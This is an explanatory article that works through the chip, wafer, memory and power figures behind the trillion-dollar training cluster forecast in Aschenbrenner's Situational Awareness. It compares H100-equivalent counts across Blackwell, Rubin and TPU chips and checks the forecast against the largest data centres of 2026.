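# The chip counts implied by the trillion-dollar cluster in Situational Awareness

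## What the essays project, and what goes into an AI chip

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Companies train large AI models on clusters, which are groups of specialised processors connected by a fast network so that they can work on one model together. Aschenbrenner estimated that the largest cluster of 2022 cost about half a billion dollars. He expected the largest of 2030 to cost a trillion dollars or more and to need over a fifth of the electricity that the United States generates. Building and running a cluster of that size would take processors, the silicon wafers from which factories cut them, memory chips, and power plants. If his figures are consistent with one another, a reader can calculate from them how many of each it would take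 and what share of world output that would be.

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. He left the company in the spring of 2024. The essays reached readers well beyond his former colleagues. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Fortune (2025) that he could imagine a general or a national security official reading them and calling for action. A specialist in AI governance praised them to the same magazine but thought the ideas were not new.

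The hardware figures come from *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argues there that money will keep flowing into AI because each tenfold increase in spending has so far brought in enough revenue to justify the next. He expected a company such as Google or Microsoft to reach AI revenue of $100 billion a year by about 2026, and the world to invest more than $1 trillion a year in AI by 2027. That investment would be about 3% of US output, which he considers large but not unprecedented, since private investors in British railways spent about 40% of a year's British GDP over the 1840s. He thinks American natural gas could supply the electricity and dozens of new factories could supply the chips, and he expects power to be the tighter limit. He thinks a cluster of about $100 billion or less will probably be enough for artificial general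 intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The trillion-dollar cluster is for superintelligence, or for general intelligence if that turns out to be harder to reach.

### The cluster table

Aschenbrenner projects the size of the world's largest training cluster at two-year intervals, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing speed of one H100, an accelerator (a processor for AI work) that Nvidia began selling in 2022, whatever chips supply that speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* measures computing capacity in the same unit, although the unit doesn't reflect differences between chips in memory and power draw.

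| Year | H100e | Cost | Power | Aschenbrenner's comparison for the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 MW | ~10,000 average homes |
| ~2024 | ~100,000 | billions | ~100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| ~2026 | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW | the Hoover Dam, or a large nuclear reactor |
| ~2028 | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW | a small or medium US state |
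| ~2030 | ~100 million | $1 trillion or more | ~100 GW | more than 20% of US electricity production |

The computing power behind the largest training runs had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2 times, a year for almost a decade, and the H100e column assumes that this continues. At that rate, a cluster grows tenfold in two years and 10,000-fold from 2022 to 2030. In an interview with the podcaster Patel on the day the essays came out (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*), Aschenbrenner called the trend "the continuation of straight lines on a graph". The column covers only hardware. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a scorecard of the forecasts, explains that he expects better algorithms to add another half order of magnitude a year, but the table leaves out that gain because it needs no extra chips.

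The starting point is the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, in a run that ended in August 2022. Aschenbrenner takes outside estimates of about 25,000 A100s, the predecessor of the H100, and counts an H100 as two to three A100s. That gives between 8,300 and 12,500 H100e, which he rounds to 10,000. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis puts the cluster at about 20,000 A100s with a peak speed of 6.28 exaFLOP per second (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), against 99 for a cluster of 100,000 H100s working in 16-bit numbers. On those figures an H100 equals 3.15 A100s, so the GPT-4 cluster comes to about 6,300 H100e, or 7,900 if it held 25,000 A100s. The first row is therefore probably too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. Because the rule multiplies the starting figure, the same correction would lower the 2030 row to between 63 and 79 million.

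A different growth rate would cause a much larger error. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5, the 2030 cluster would hold 16 million H100e; at 0.6 it would hold 630 million. There have been too few very large training runs to rule out either rate. Aschenbrenner calls the numbers "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations", and he says that a trillion dollars might well buy a cluster 4.5 orders of magnitude larger than GPT-4's, or about 316 million H100e, instead of four. The table's figures are best read as powers of ten, each of which could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and by more in the later years.

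The cost column requires more assumptions. Aschenbrenner reaches $500 million for the GPT-4 cluster in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour for two to three years comes to between $440 million and $660 million. Buying 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each comes to $250 million, which he doubles because Nvidia's processors make up about half the cost of a cluster and the rest goes to buildings, power, cooling and networking. The common figure of $100 million for GPT-4 counts only three months' rent. He counts the whole cluster because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months.

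Ten thousand times $500 million is $5 trillion, so a $1 trillion cluster in 2030 requires computing power to become about five times cheaper. Aschenbrenner supposes that each dollar buys something like 35% more of it every year, but he does not say from which year. Over the six years from 2024, the date of the H100 price he uses, that rate makes computing power six times cheaper and brings the cluster's cost to about $830 billion. Over eight years, it makes computing power eleven times cheaper and brings the cost to about $450 billion. He also notes that the leading AI processors seem to have improved less than tenfold per dollar over the past decade, which is under 26% a year, and he expects the pace to slow if anything. At 26% for six years, the cluster would cost about $1.26 trillion. That is still consistent with his estimate of "$1 trillion or more", but the estimate would fit less well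 if progress slowed much further.

Aschenbrenner allows one kilowatt per H100e in every row, so the power column repeats the H100e column in other units. A 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, and the United States generates about 4,250 a year, which gives the 20% in the last row.

In 2024 the evidence for the rows covering later years was purchases, plans and rumours. Meta's chief executive had bought 350,000 H100s (only about 45,000 of them for his largest training clusters), Amazon had bought a 1 GW site next to a nuclear plant, and there was talk of a 1 GW cluster in Kuwait with 1.4 million H100e. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company formerly called X.AI, reported 1.7 GW of rated computing capacity at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. A company's largest cluster can be smaller than its total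 capacity, but this total puts the 2026 row's cluster of about 1 GW well within reach. Elon Musk told investors that he would be surprised if the company brought less than 13 GW online by the end of 2027. That would make a 10 GW cluster in 2028 conceivable if one company put most of its capacity to a single use, but the forecast comes from a seller, and he named power, cooling and electrical equipment as constraints.

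### The industry table

A training cluster uses only part of the world's AI chips. Companies need many more to run models for customers (inference), and several firms may build giant clusters at once. Aschenbrenner therefore made a separate table for the whole industry, in which investment roughly doubles each year while the largest cluster triples.

| Year | Annual AI investment | Accelerators shipped (H100e) | Power as share of US electricity production | Chips as share of current leading-edge TSMC wafer output |
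|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ~$150 billion | ~5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| ~2026 | ~$500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | ~25% |
| ~2028 | ~$2 trillion | ~100 million | 20% | ~100% |
| ~2030 | ~$8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 4 times current capacity |

The cluster table counts chips in one place, whereas the shipments here are a year's production. TSMC, in the last column, is the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors and most other advanced chips. For 2024, Aschenbrenner started with Nvidia, which he expected to ship about 5 million data-centre processors that year. Its data-centre sales were about to reach $25 billion a quarter. He then added the chips of Google, Amazon, Meta and AMD. He extrapolated the later rows from the 2024 row and labels them as rough, like the others.

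Working backwards from the percentages makes two of the vaguer entries more definite. US production of 4,250 terawatt-hours a year is an average of 485 GW. Twenty per cent of that is 97 GW, enough for 97 million H100e at one kilowatt each, which matches the 2028 shipment figure. The 100% in the 2030 row corresponds to about 485 million. The wafer column gives a similar total. Aschenbrenner puts TSMC's capacity at 150,000 wafers a month on its 5 nm process and 100,000 on its 3 nm process, or 3 million a year together, and estimates about 35 H100s per wafer. Four times that capacity would yield 420 million H100e. "Many hundreds of millions" in 2030 therefore means between 400 and 500 million, if a wafer then supplies no more computing power than it did in 2024.

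The printed 5–10% share for 2024 holds only if the total is limited to TSMC's 3 and 5 nm wafers. TSMC also makes about 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, and including them would lower the share to 3–6%. The electricity column covers only the chips shipped in each year and leaves out those already in service. If shipments double every year, all the earlier years together come to about as many chips as the latest one, so actual electricity demand could be nearly twice the printed share unless owners retire old chips quickly.

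Aschenbrenner now has a financial stake in this build-out through his hedge fund, also named Situational Awareness. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*, a column on his November 2026 letter to investors, discusses the fund's bets on Anthropic, memory makers and sellers of computing power, but reports no new figures for cluster sizes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评*, reports that he still puts hardware growth at about threefold a year, the same pace as in the cluster table. The only change he considered was in the 2024 interview with Patel, where he said that the 10 GW cluster of 2028 might come sooner.

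### The making of an H100

Nvidia designs the H100, and TSMC manufactures it on its 5 nm process (the name refers to a generation of technology and no longer to the size of any particular feature). TSMC starts with a wafer, a polished silicon disc 300 mm across, and builds transistors and wiring on it in dozens of layers. For each layer, machines project a pattern onto the wafer with ultraviolet light, then etch material away or deposit more. Making the chip takes months.

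The finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles called dies. The H100's logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, measures about 814 square millimetres, which is very large for a chip. A wafer has enough area for 86 of them, but fewer fit because the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round, and dust or faults in the pattern spoil some of those that do. The share of dies that a manufacturer can sell is called the yield. Situational Awareness gives a figure of roughly 35 H100s per wafer, which allows for both kinds of loss.

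A logic die on its own would spend much of its time waiting for data, so Nvidia surrounds it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made by other companies, including SK Hynix in South Korea. These companies make dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on separate wafers. They then thin the dies, stack them and connect them vertically with thousands of tiny copper channels. An H100 has five stacks of eight DRAM dies each, for 80 gigabytes in all.

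The logic die and the memory then have to sit so close together that an ordinary circuit board could not carry the wiring between them. TSMC joins them with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The company prepares another silicon wafer that holds only fine wiring, sets the logic dies and the HBM stacks on top, cuts the wafer into separate units and mounts each on a base that plugs into a circuit board. The industry measures CoWoS capacity in these packaging wafers, which are separate from the logic wafers. A fault at this stage is expensive because it can ruin a good logic die and five good stacks of memory at once.

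A packaged accelerator cannot train anything by itself. Server makers typically put eight H100s in one machine with ordinary processors, storage and network cards. The owner of a data centre fills racks with these servers, links them with switches and cables, and supplies electricity and cooling. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself. SemiAnalysis, which Aschenbrenner quotes, estimates about 1,400 watts when the chip's share of everything around it is included. Aschenbrenner uses one kilowatt per H100e, so he assumes that later chips will do more computation per watt.

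Each of these stages uses a fixed amount of something per chip, so each can be counted separately. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size in the 2024 row, needs about 2,900 logic wafers at 35 chips a wafer, 500,000 HBM stacks containing 4 million DRAM dies, and 100,000 good packages. It fills 12,500 servers and draws 140 MW, compared with 100 MW in the table. The processors cost $2.5 billion at $25,000 each, and the cluster costs about $5 billion if they are half of the total. Any one of the ratios can be changed without changing the rest. If a wafer yielded 50 H100s instead of 35, the cluster would need 2,000 wafers but the same number of memory stacks.

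Counting in H100e also hides changes in these ratios from one generation of chips to the next. Aschenbrenner describes the B100, Nvidia's model after the H100, as two H100s stapled together, so the same computing power takes about half as many packages but roughly the same area of logic silicon. Estimates of the share of spending that goes to chips also differ. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts chips at 60–70% of data-centre spending, while Aschenbrenner assumes half. At 65%, the cluster in the example would cost $3.8 billion instead of $5 billion.

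The stages also need separate counts because they use different factories. A DRAM plant cannot make logic dies, and spare logic wafers cannot relieve a shortage of packaging. The stage that can support the fewest accelerators therefore limits how many the world can finish in a year. Aschenbrenner thought logic wafers were the easier part in 2024, because TSMC already had large leading-edge factories and AI chips took up less than a tenth of their output. CoWoS lines and HBM are more specialised to AI and had no similar capacity to divert, so he expected them to limit production in the near term.

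## How many accelerators the H100-equivalent figures stand for

The 2028 cluster in Aschenbrenner's table has 10 million H100e, but it would contain fewer physical chips because newer accelerators are faster than the H100. The number of chips is the H100e figure divided by the number of H100s that one newer chip replaces. That ratio depends on the chip and, for the newest chips, also on the numerical precision they use.

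### The definition

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives an exact definition of the H100-equivalent (H100e) in its database *AI Chip Sales*. Epoch divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The seventh generation of Google's accelerator, the TPU, performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of these TPUs count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch chose the H100 as the baseline because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

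A computer stores an 8-bit number in eight binary digits, or bits. Sixteen bits allow more precision but take up twice the memory and need larger circuits, so a chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers. An H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit and 989 trillion in 16-bit, according to *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an online reference for engineers. AI companies accept the lower precision when it does little harm to the model.

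"Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" speeds, which are twice as high because they assume that half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that programmers mostly ignored this feature because forcing half the values to zero made models less accurate. Nvidia's specifications for its current chips mix the two kinds of figure. Dividing a new chip's sparse speed by an H100's dense speed gives twice the true ratio.

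Epoch AI's definition has varied. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) compared chips by their 16-bit speed. For its database of computing clusters, Epoch takes a cluster's highest speed in 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers and divides it by the H100's 8-bit speed. It warns that the result "isn't a well defined measurement". Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has 37,632 AMD chips and a 16-bit speed of 14.4 exaFLOP per second. Epoch counts it as 7,283 H100e, but dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed would give about 14,600, twice as many.

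Epoch argues that the number format seldom matters when comparing chips. If every chip doubles its speed when the numbers are half as long, the ratio between two chips is the same in either format. This was true of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's, but not of Rubin, the one after Blackwell.

### Rubin as a test of the unit

Nvidia rates one Rubin at 4 petaFLOP per second in dense 16-bit arithmetic (a petaFLOP is a million billion operations). Its 8-bit rating is 17.5 petaFLOP per second, so halving the length of the numbers makes the chip more than four times as fast.

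Chu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing Rubin with the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks, which reach 2.5 petaFLOP per second in 16-bit and 5 in 8-bit. Rubin has 224 processing blocks instead of 160 (1.4 times as many), a 25% higher clock speed, and twice as many 8-bit and 4-bit operations per block in each clock cycle. Multiplying the three gains gives 3.5, which matches the step from 5 to 17.5 petaFLOP in 8-bit. Nvidia did not increase the number of 16-bit operations per block, so only the first two gains apply there. They would give 1.75 times, but Nvidia's rating of 4 petaFLOP is 1.6 times Blackwell's. Chu and colleagues think Nvidia expects most training and inference to move to the shorter formats.

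One Rubin equals 4.0 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and 8.8 in 8-bit. In 4-bit arithmetic, Rubin reaches 35 petaFLOP per second. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits and can at best process 4-bit numbers at its 8-bit speed, so one Rubin equals almost 18 H100s for 4-bit work.

The table gives dense speeds in petaFLOP per second for one package, along with its memory and its number of compute dies (logic dies).

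| Accelerator | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | HBM (GB) | Compute dies | H100e, 16-bit | H100e, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 180 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 2 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | 2.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 192 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

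Some of these entries are calculated, because Nvidia publishes Blackwell's speeds for boards of eight chips and its 8-bit and 16-bit figures assume sparsity. The B200 board's 72 petaFLOP in 8-bit becomes 36 dense, or 4.5 per chip. Nvidia's *DGX B200 datasheet* (2026) gives 1,440 GB of memory for eight B200 chips. Nvidia's total of 2.1 terabytes per B300 board works out to about 263 GB per chip, but the table uses the 288 GB that the server maker Supermicro gives in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025).

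Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists Ironwood's speed as 42.5 exaFLOP per second for a group of 9,216 chips, or 4.6 petaFLOP per second each. The analysis site XPU.pub infers that two 8-bit units share each 16-bit path, which would make the chip half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* identifies two compute dies and eight memory stacks in a photograph of the package.

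The number of H100s that Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, equals depends on the number format used to compare them. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) gives its peak speed as 12.6 petaFLOP per second in 4-bit. XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* notes that Google has not published its speed in other formats. The 8t equals 6.4 H100s in 4-bit, and 3.2 in 8-bit if it runs at half the speed in that format.

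### Packages in 10 million and 100 million H100e

Ten million H100s perform 9,890 exaFLOP per second in 16-bit. Dividing that by a Rubin's 4 petaFLOP gives 2.5 million Rubins. The same division for each chip and format gives the number of packages, in millions, that would supply 10 million H100e:

| Accelerator | If the unit means 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
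| B200 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| B300 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Rubin | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Ironwood | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

For the 100 million H100e of 2030, every figure is ten times larger: 44 million B200s, or 25 million Rubins in 16-bit terms and 11 million in 8-bit terms. Most Blackwell chips are in Nvidia's large racks, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Nvidia rates those versions about 10% faster. At that rating, the Blackwell totals are roughly 4 million for 10 million H100e and 40 million for 100 million.

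The middle column applies to companies that train in 8-bit numbers, as Epoch understands the major laboratories now commonly do. The 16-bit column gives the largest count of Rubins and so the more cautious estimate of what factories would have to produce. Neither column is a forecast for 2030, because a company building a cluster then would presumably buy the fastest chips on sale. Nvidia is already preparing the software for Feynman, the architecture after Rubin. If the chips on sale by then are faster than Rubin, 25 million is too many.

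Chip sales figures can differ by another factor of two, because Nvidia has used the word GPU (graphics processing unit, its name for an accelerator) both for a package and for a single die. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was counting dies when he announced that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, so Epoch halved the figure to 3 million packages. Nvidia first named its Rubin rack NVL144 for its 144 compute dies, then renamed the same hardware NVL72 for its 72 packages.

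### Speed on paper and speed in use

These conversions all use peak speeds, which chips seldom reach. A chip may have to wait for data from its memory or from other chips in the cluster. Rubin's memory delivers data about 2.8 times as fast as Blackwell's, so a task limited by memory speed might gain less than the 3.5 times calculated from peak speeds.

Nvidia expects that training a model with 10 trillion parameters will take a quarter as many Rubins as Blackwell chips from its GB200 racks. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that only part of it works on each piece of text. On that projection, one Rubin would do the work of about ten H100s, more than its 8-bit ratio of 8.8. The projection deserves some caution because Nvidia makes the chip, and a different kind of model could give a different result.

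CoreWeave, a cloud company, also made early measurements for inference by running the language model DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production Rubin rack. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, compared the results with their own for racks of B300-generation chips, though they had not verified CoreWeave's numbers. For each megawatt of power, Rubin produced about twice as much text when every user received up to 100 tokens (word fragments) a second. At about 200 tokens a second, it produced four times as much, so no single conversion factor fits both cases. The advantage per chip would be larger because a Rubin draws more power than a Blackwell.

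The gap between peak speed and useful work can also widen over time. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. A count of H100e would leave out much of the growth in agentic inference capacity.

### How the essays use the unit

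Aschenbrenner does not define the H100e by any number format, but a remark about prices in *Situational Awareness* suggests where his range of two to three A100s to an H100 comes from. He says the H100 is twice as good as the A100 at roughly twice the cost if one ignores 8-bit arithmetic, and puts the improvement per dollar at perhaps 1.5 times if one includes it. At roughly twice the cost, that improvement implies a chip about three times as good.

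At peak speed, an H100 does slightly more than three times as many 16-bit operations a second as an A100. The ratio is much higher in 8-bit because the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode (floating point is the kind of number that training normally uses) and is limited to its 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations a second. An H100 working in 8-bit does 6.3 times as many. By that measure, the GPT-4 cluster's 25,000 A100s equal only 3,900 H100s, half the 16-bit figure. Aschenbrenner's range of two to three is closer to the 16-bit ratio and may also reflect the H100's memory, which is only 1.7 times as fast as the A100's.

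Aschenbrenner's rule fits the specifications of the generation after the H100. He counts the B100 as two or more H100s, and the B200, a somewhat faster chip of the same generation, equals 2.3 H100s in both formats. He wrote before Rubin, when readers had little reason to ask which format he meant.

### The fleet and the training cluster of 2027

*Situational Awareness* gives another set of hardware figures in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, where Aschenbrenner argues that AI systems able to do the work of AI researchers would soon produce far more capable systems. To estimate how many of these automated researchers could work at once, he uses the number of chips he expects to be available in 2027. He expects "GPU fleets in the 10s of millions" and training clusters of more than 10 million A100-equivalents, with still larger fleets for inference.

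Situational Awareness gives no unit for the fleet in the main text, but a footnote uses A100-equivalents. It assumes that an A100 rents for $1 an hour. At OpenAI's price for GPT-4 Turbo, about 3 cents per thousand tokens, a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens, which is taken as an A100's hourly output. The fleet produces about a trillion tokens an hour, which takes 30 million A100-equivalents. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, the fleet could do the thinking of about 170 million people. The footnote rounds this to 200 million and sets aside half of the chips for experiments, leaving 100 million automated researchers.

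At two to three A100s per H100, a training cluster of 10 million A100-equivalents is 3.3 to 5 million H100e. The cluster table has no row for 2027, but growth of half an order of magnitude a year from the 1 million of 2026 gives 3.2 million. The end of 2027 is a fairer date for the comparison, because Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to match the best human researchers by then. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and five and a third years of growth at the same rate would make its cluster about 460 times larger, or 11.6 million A100-equivalents. That is 4.6 million H100e, so the two chapters agree. A reader who mistook the 10 million for H100e would think that Aschenbrenner had put the 2028 cluster a year early.

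The fleet of 30 million A100-equivalents comes to 10 to 15 million H100e. Aschenbrenner does not say whether it belongs to one company or to the whole industry. His industry table implies shipments of about 24 million H100e in 2026 and 97 million in 2028, which puts 2027 at about 48 million if shipments double each year. The fleet would be between a fifth and a third of 2027 shipments, which is too small for the whole industry but plausible for a leading company.

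Actual chip sales make the 2027 fleet look more achievable than it did in 2024. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's installed AI chips exceeded 15 million H100e, on Epoch's 8-bit definition. The 2027 fleet is therefore about as large as all the AI chips installed at the beginning of 2026. If world capacity kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, it would reach about 100 million H100e by January 2028, and the fleet would need 10–15% of it.

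### What the essays leave open

Aschenbrenner's figures fix a cluster's computing speed, but not how many packages or dies it contains or how much memory it has. Ten million H100e means about 10,000 exaFLOP per second in 16-bit, or twice as many operations in 8-bit. The 2028 cluster would contain 10 million compute dies with H100s, 8.8 million with B200s, and 4.9 million with Rubins in 16-bit terms, or 2.3 million if the Rubins work in 8-bit. The dies differ in size and TSMC makes them on different processes, so these totals do not translate directly into wafers.

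Memory per H100e varies differently, because designers choose the amount of memory separately from the speed of the logic. A B300 has the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds as a B200 but 60% more memory. The B300 has 127 GB per H100e, and the H100 has 80 GB. A Rubin has 71 GB per H100e when rated by 16-bit speed and 33 GB when rated by 8-bit speed. Two clusters rated at 10 million H100e could therefore differ almost fourfold in the memory they need.

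## How many accelerators ten and a hundred gigawatts would run

Aschenbrenner's power figures give a second way to count the chips in a cluster. Dividing 10 GW by the power one accelerator needs gives the most accelerators a 10 GW site can run. The result depends on what engineers count as one accelerator's power, but not on the number format they use to compare chip speeds.

### All-in power

An accelerator's all-in power is the electricity it uses plus its share of the electricity used by everything that keeps it running. Epoch AI calculates this for the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's racks. Including the rest of the server (ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips) multiplies the accelerator's own power by 1.53. Network switches and management machines outside the servers add 14% to that, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 40% to the new total. All-in power is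 therefore 2.44 times the accelerator's own power, so the accelerators themselves use about 41% of the electricity.

IT power is the power drawn by a data centre's computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by its IT power. Epoch's PUE of 1.4 is a peak value, for a site at full load. The average over a year is usually lower, and Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A site's gigawatts can refer to either IT power or total power. Aschenbrenner includes cooling, so his 10 GW is total power.

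In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) allow 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s, or 1,275 watts per chip. A PUE of 1.1 raises that to 1.4 kW, the SemiAnalysis figure that Aschenbrenner quotes. Epoch's allowances for switches outside the server and for peak cooling raise it to 2.0 kW. The lower figure is suitable for estimating an efficient building's power use over a whole year, and the higher one for deciding how large a power connection to install.

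Real sites may need less power than the equipment ratings imply. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* puts Colossus 1, an earlier data centre from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 300 MW, with roughly 200,000 Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 30,000 Blackwells. Epoch's method puts the rated maximum for the IT equipment alone at about 350 MW. The difference is probably partly because servers seldom all reach their maximum at the same time.

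Situational Awareness assumes a fixed 1 kW per H100e up to 2030, which allows for only a little improvement in computation per watt. Aschenbrenner argued that designers could move to the lowest workable number format only once, and would then depend on better manufacturing processes, which arrive slowly. Cooling, networking and storage already took about half of an H100's all-in power and would still need electricity however much the chip improved.

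At 1 kW each, 10 GW would run 10 million H100s and 100 GW would run 100 million. At 1.4 kW, they would run 7.1 million and 71 million, and at 2.0 kW, 4.9 million and 49 million. If the cluster consisted of H100s, the power Aschenbrenner lists would be too small for the chips he lists by a factor of 1.4 to 2. But no company would fill a 2028 cluster with a chip from 2022, so the useful comparison is with later generations.

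### Blackwell and Rubin

A good measurement of power per Blackwell chip comes from a data centre in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses as part of its Stargate building programme. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that the developer, Crusoe, disclosed 50,000 Blackwell chips per building. Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. That is 2.94 kW per chip all-in, or 2.1 kW of IT power assuming a PUE of 1.4.

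A Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's racks equals about 2.5 H100s in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. One H100e therefore takes 1.16 kW, and a gigawatt can power about 860,000 H100e. Aschenbrenner's figure of 1 kW was too low for the H100 but is close to right for Blackwell.

Company statements about IT power give similar figures per chip. A share-registration filing that Epoch AI cites for Colossus 2, the newer Memphis site of Musk's company, lists at least 220,000 additional GB300s (the rack version of the B300) with over 400 MW, or about 1.8 kW each. Global AI (2026), a cloud company, announced 7,000 GB300s on 16 MW in New York, or 2.3 kW each. Sherwood News lists 4 to 5 million GPUs for the 10 GW that Nvidia and OpenAI planned to build together, or 2 to 2.5 kW each. If all of those GPUs were Blackwells, they would amount to 10 to 13 million H100e, which closely matches the 2028 row of the cluster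 table, provided the 10 GW is IT power.

Rubin's power draw has to be inferred. In CoreWeave's early test, Rubin produced about twice as much text per megawatt as Blackwell-generation racks at moderate speeds, and its peak 8-bit speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's. If both chips reached the same share of their peak speed in that test, a Rubin would draw about 1.75 times as much power as a Blackwell, or roughly 5 kW all-in. The true figure could easily be 4 or 6 kW.

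| Accelerator | All-in power per chip | Chips on 10 GW | H100e per GW | H100e on 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, efficient building | 1.4 kW | 7.1 million | 0.71 million | 7.1 million |
| H100, peak load | 2.0 kW | 4.9 million | 0.49 million | 4.9 million |
| Blackwell (Abilene) | 2.9 kW | 3.4 million | 0.86 million | 8.6 million |
| Rubin, by 16-bit speed | ~5 kW | 2 million | 0.8 million | 8 million |
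| Rubin, by 8-bit speed | ~5 kW | 2 million | 1.8 million | 18 million |

For 100 GW, the chip and H100e totals are ten times larger, with 34 million Blackwells or about 20 million Rubins. Each new generation needs more electricity per chip, so a fixed power supply runs fewer chips even as their combined computing speed rises.

On these numbers, Rubin is no more efficient than Blackwell in 16-bit speed, and its whole advantage comes from the shorter formats. Aschenbrenner's argument about number formats holds up well, but he was writing when the H100's 8-bit mode was new and may have underestimated how much further Nvidia could take it. The 8-bit figure would be 2.2 million H100e per gigawatt at 4 kW per Rubin and 1.5 million at 6 kW, both well above the 1 million he assumed.

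### The largest sites of 2026

The cluster table gives about 1 million H100e and 1 GW for 2026. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres, and these were the five largest by IT power in late 2026. The last two columns are calculated from Epoch's figures, and the final one uses its estimate that total power is 20–50% higher than IT power.

| Site and owner | IT power | H100e | IT power per H100e | Total power per H100e |
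|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 kW | 1.0–1.3 kW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW | 1.5–1.9 kW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW | 1.0–1.2 kW |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 0.88 kW | 1.1–1.3 kW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 kW | 1.0–1.2 kW |

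Two sites have passed a million H100e, and both need somewhat more than 1 GW of total power. Aschenbrenner's table was therefore accurate on both chip count and power for 2026, two and a half years ahead. It was also accurate for 2024, when Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 became the largest site in September with about 100,000 H100e. The record for the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, compared with 3.2-fold in the table, though given errors in the data, the rate could be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

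The ratios are less certain than their precision implies. Epoch often doesn't know which chips a site contains. In those cases, it estimates the site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then estimates the computing speed from that power and the chips the owner is known to buy. The ratio of power to H100e for such a site therefore mostly reflects the assumption about the chips. Epoch estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

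Abilene and Colossus 2 provide better evidence because the companies disclosed chip numbers. Epoch AI estimated at least 830 MW for the servers at Colossus 2 in June 2026. The cooling equipment was enough for about 850 MW of IT power, and the gas turbines for about 900 MW. The three figures are within 10% of one another.

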